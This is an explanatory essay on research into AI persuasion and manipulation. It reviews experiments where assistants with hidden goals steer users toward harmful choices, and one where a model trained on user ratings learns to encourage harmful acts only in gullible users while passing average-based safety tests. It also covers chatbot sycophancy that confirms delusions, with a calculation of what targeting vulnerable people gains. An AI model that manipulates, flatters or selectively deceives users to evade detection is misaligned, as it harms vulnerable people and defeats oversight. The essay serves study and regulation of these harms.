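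Simulated conversations can also differ from human ones in ways unrelated to personality. In the charity conversations, people typically revealed about halfway through whether they would donate, then chatted about practical details and said goodbye. In a collection of dialogues between GPT-based programs, the program being persuaded usually remained skeptical until the last message or two and then gave in.

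## How a persuasive AI could exploit differences between people

People who score high on a susceptibility questionnaire give in to an AI adviser slightly more often than others. Someone selling a bad product through a chatbot might profit from that difference, and perhaps more from differences that questionnaires don't detect. The seller's gain would depend on how well a model can identify the people who give in, and on how much more readily they do so than others.

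### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed invented problems with an assistant based on GPT-4o. About half had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others had to decide how to deal with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

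Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. When choosing a tracker, for example, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, one that exceeded the person's budget, and one whose subscription fees would add up over time. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, chatted for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants. They told the neutral one to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden goal, scored in points: 100 if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and 0 for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulation tactics, such as false urgency and guilt trips.

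| Share of decisions that changed | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The article's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures, but those in the table are the ones that add up to 100% with the unchanged decisions.)

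The hidden goal made harmful changes about 30 percentage points more common in both kinds of problem. Adding the list of tactics had no detectable further effect, though it may have made the assistant's influence easier to notice. In open comments about the purchases, 29% of people whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal, but this difference could be due to chance. The hidden goal's effects were large, but the products were imaginary and nobody's pay depended on choosing well.

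Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that went with harmful changes. Emotional stability made no detectable difference in either kind of problem. People with lower self-esteem made slightly worse changes in their purchases (p = 0.03), which the researchers read as a sign that less confident people defer to AI. This is weak evidence. Their statistical model estimated the effects of 27 characteristics and circumstances for each kind of problem, so chance alone should have produced two or three significant results among the 54, and there were two. (The other linked a sense of obligation to return favors with better emotional decisions.)

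The model pooled all three assistants and did not test whether a trait mattered more with the manipulative ones, so even a solid result would not have been specific to manipulation. People with high self-esteem may have chosen better with any of the assistants.

All three assistants also received the participant's scores on a ten-item personality test, and the researchers told the manipulative ones to consider the weaknesses that go with each personality. No group talked to a manipulative assistant that lacked the scores, so we can't tell whether having them helped. To protect participants, the researchers turned away anyone with a current mental or physical illness, which probably excluded some of the most vulnerable people.

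### How a model can learn to single people out

Sabour and colleagues told their assistants to manipulate people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to do this, and to choose whom to target, from ordinary-looking feedback.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The model held conversations with simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the process repeated.

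In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for users who described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Notes about each user's background described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

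Suppose 2 of every 100 users are gameable, meaning they give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while the other 98 give one only to sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives the rest sound advice gets all 100. If anything in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, training for approval will favor this last strategy, even if nobody programs it.

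In the experiment, when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and still advised the others properly. The exact clue didn't matter much, since the model also learned to target these users when their notes did not call them gullible.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples hardly reduced the behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but it could also make the model's behavior subtler. A travel assistant that could no longer learn to lie about failed bookings learned to talk people out of booking. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no worse than before on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These tests measure how a model treats people in general,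 so they can easily miss harm to a few.

It is unclear how likely this is outside a simulation. The simulated users reliably rewarded bad advice, and their notes made them easy to tell apart, whereas real people rate few conversations and do so for many reasons. But developers do train on user ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

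*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that real users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that the user had already acted against their own values, often with regret.

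The researchers then tested a scoring model of the kind developers use to train assistants. When they used its scores to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of risky replies changed little. So the scoring model didn't encourage risky replies as strongly as raw ratings might, but it didn't discourage them either. Neither analysis tested whether Claude had learned, as the small model did, to treat some users worse than others.

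### What a persuader gains by choosing its targets

Suppose a persuader can talk with any of a million people and knows how each would score on the susceptibility questionnaire. In the adviser experiments, people were 3.9 percentage points more likely to yield for each additional standard deviation in that score.

In a bell-shaped distribution, the top tenth of people average about 1.75 SD above the mean. They should therefore be easier to persuade by

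1.75 × 3.9 ≈ 7 percentage points

A chatbot won't usually have the questionnaire, but it might guess the score from how someone writes. If its guesses correlate with the real scores at 0.3, the people it places in the top tenth will really average only 0.3 × 1.75 ≈ 0.53 SD above the mean. The gain falls to

0.3 × 1.75 × 3.9 ≈ 2 percentage points

The table assumes that 60% of people adopt the persuader's answer on average, which is roughly what happened in those experiments.

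| Whom the persuader talks to | Conversations | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 60% | 600,000 |
| A random tenth | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| The top tenth by guessed score | 100,000 | 62% | 62,000 |
| The top tenth by real score | 100,000 | 67% | 67,000 |

Talking to everyone persuades about nine times as many people as talking to the best-chosen tenth. Targeting reduces the conversations needed for each success by only about 10% with perfect knowledge of the scores and 3% with the guesses. That reduction might matter to a fraudster who spends weeks on each victim, but it matters much less for a chatbot that can easily talk to everyone. Adapting the argument to each person also seems to add little, judging by the small average effect of personalization in the political trials.

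However, the calculation rests on a questionnaire, and a chatbot that remembers its users may have something better to go on. It can observe how often someone has given in before. Suppose yielding in a single conversation has a reliability of only 0.10, like the least reliable version of the Yale test. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a score based on ten conversations has a reliability of about 0.53, and should correlate with yielding in the eleventh at

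√(0.53 × 0.10) ≈ 0.23

The questionnaire's correlation was only about 0.08. If 60% of people yield on average, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to about 11 percentage points per standard deviation, and the top tenth would yield about 20 points more often than average. This is an illustration, because the reliability figure comes from high-school students who read printed articles in the 1970s. But it shows why weak results for personality questionnaires don't make targeting harmless. Scammers already use a crude version of this method when they drop people who keep raising doubts.

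The calculation is least accurate when a few people respond very strongly. Suppose 2% of users would follow a chatbot's harmful suggestion 90% of the time, and everyone else would do so 1% of the time. On average, 2.8% of users would comply. Now suppose a program flags 80% of the vulnerable users and 5% of the others. It would flag 6.5% of all users, and about 23% of those would comply. By talking only to the flagged users, about one in 15, the persuader would get more than half the successes it would get by talking to everyone.

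Research on ordinary volunteers could easily miss such a group. If it made up 2% of the population, the 671 students who filled in the questionnaire would have included about 13 such people, and fewer if they avoid experiments or researchers screen them out. We could learn almost nothing about them from an average slope of 3.9 points per SD.

Misleading only a few people could also help a persuasive AI avoid being caught. If a chatbot misleads everyone, users will soon complain, but if it misleads only 2% of them, it may look fine in any test based on averages.

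### People in distress: how often things go wrong

People in a mental health crisis might be one such group. The evidence about them includes large counts of conversations and individual cases, which are useful for different questions.

In the largest count, Sharma and colleagues had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

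About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. The risk also rose steadily with the user's vulnerability. This may be because distressed people are easier to influence, but they may also bring up subjects that give an assistant more opportunity to do harm. Claude also judged both vulnerability and risk from the same conversation, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

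These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people were affected. If every user had 100 conversations a year and the severe cases were spread at random, about 7% of users would have at least one within the year. If the cases were concentrated in users who each had ten, fewer than 1% of users would be affected. Sharma and colleagues could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so their figures fit either case. The classification is also imprecise. Over 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but severe cases are so rare that even a small share of misratings could make their estimated rate substantially wrong.

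OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, according to the psychiatric case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. The estimate covers everyone with these signs, whatever the cause, including people who were already ill when they started using a chatbot. It therefore doesn't measure how many people became ill, or got worse, because of one.

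In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, Claude agreed with users more often than it made things up. Typically, a user described a suspicion, such as being under surveillance, and asked whether it was crazy. Claude confirmed the suspicion, and the user built on the answer. In the persuasion trials, by contrast, an AI argued for a position the person often did not hold. Someone who is hard to talk out of a belief may be especially easy to harm by agreeing with it, yet would score as resistant on a test of how readily people change their minds.

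### Case reports of delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected chat logs, some with the help of a support group, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person, whereas the political trials averaged seven exchanges.

Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

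These percentages are based on the logs of 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. We can't use them to estimate how often chatbots call themselves sentient in other conversations, or how many users develop delusions. Without a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, we also can't tell which features of the logs were unusual. Messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience were more common in longer conversations, but these messages could have prolonged the conversations or become more likely as the conversations went on.

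The order of events is often unclear as well. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. Chatting may have made his recovery harder, but it can hardly have caused his psychosis.

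Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that existing vulnerabilities combine with heavy use and a chatbot's sycophancy. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that the danger builds over days or weeks, which would make testing single replies a poor safeguard. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Of the seven articles on the subject in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the seventh used simulated users. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, concludes that existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis.

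These cases are a good reason not to assume that healthy volunteers chatting for nine minutes represent everyone, though they don't prove that a few percent of people respond to chatbots in an extreme way.

### Warnings and fact-checking

If nobody can reliably identify who is vulnerable, it makes sense to look for protection that works for most people. The simplest option is to warn people, which psychologists tested long before chatbots.

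Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), combined experiments in which researchers warned people that a persuasive message was coming. In 17 studies, warned people were on average 0.38 SD less persuaded by the message than unwarned people, so the typical warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of unwarned people.

In seven studies, though, people who had been warned still ended up, on average, 0.21 SD closer to the message's position than people who got no message at all. The results varied so much between studies that the true average could be zero.

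Before the message arrives, a warning can have the opposite effect and move people towards the position they expect to hear. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, warned people had moved 0.37 SD. The shift was 0.71 SD if they expected an expert and almost zero if they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose the argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift largely vanished if the researchers canceled the message. On subjects with immediate personal consequences, people tended to resist from the start.

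So a warning that presents AI as irresistibly persuasive could briefly make people more agreeable. Warnings about AI persuasion have had mixed results, and knowing an adviser's motives may not be enough, because people still have to work out what is wrong with the advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

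Checking the facts addresses that problem more directly, but only if people do it. Digital Trends described a 2026 experiment at Penn State University in which 477 people used a fake AI health assistant that gave them some false information, including a claim that ginger could work better than chemotherapy. Some used a friendly version that made small talk and remembered details, and others used a flat, mechanical one. People trusted the friendly version more, even when it was wrong.

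Seeing a button for verifying the information made almost no difference. People who used it came to trust the assistant much less, but only half of participants did so when given the choice. Even a perfect fact-checker would not protect the other half, who may well be the least suspicious. Those who used the button may also have had doubts already, which would explain part of the difference in trust between them and the others.

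People see automatic feedback even if they don't suspect the adviser. In the adviser experiments, it more than halved the share of people misled by a consistently wrong adviser. But such feedback is easy to give on quiz questions and much harder to give on relationship advice, where there may be no correct answer to show.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2, 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

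The evidence supports only part of the list of vulnerabilities. The political trials showed no sign of a large difference in how easily younger and older adults were persuaded. In the experiment with misleading advertisements, excitement or frustration affected the two age groups similarly. These studies did not include children, for whom the case for protection may be much stronger.

Disability fits the reports of delusions better. But the definition of disability the Act refers to requires a long-term impairment, so it is less clear whether the ban protects someone in a first, sudden crisis.

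Evidence about economic situation is scarce. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the 14 people with neither a full-time nor a part-time job made somewhat worse purchases than full-time workers, but that group was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific situation. Loneliness doesn't count because anyone can experience it, although scammers deliberately look for lonely people.

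The list also omits trust in AI, a dislike of effortful thinking and passing emotional arousal. Gullibility isn't on the list either, though Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to target gullible users and mislead them. Article 5(1)(a) partly closes this gap by banning purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the victim is, provided that they seriously impair informed choice and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

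Research on persuasion supports this general ban better than the list, since there is little evidence that adults in the listed groups are much easier to persuade than others. The list is easier to justify on other grounds, such as the harm that deception causes. For example, a pensioner who loses her savings has less time to earn them back than a younger person, even if she was no easier to deceive.

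Both rules can apply to a harmful effect even if the company did not intend it, which matters for models that learn to target people without instructions. But someone has to find the targeting first, and tests of average behavior are likely to miss it. Regulators could instead send a chatbot the same request from two invented users who differ only in background, as Williams and colleagues did, and compare the replies. They would still have to guess which differences the chatbot had learned to use.
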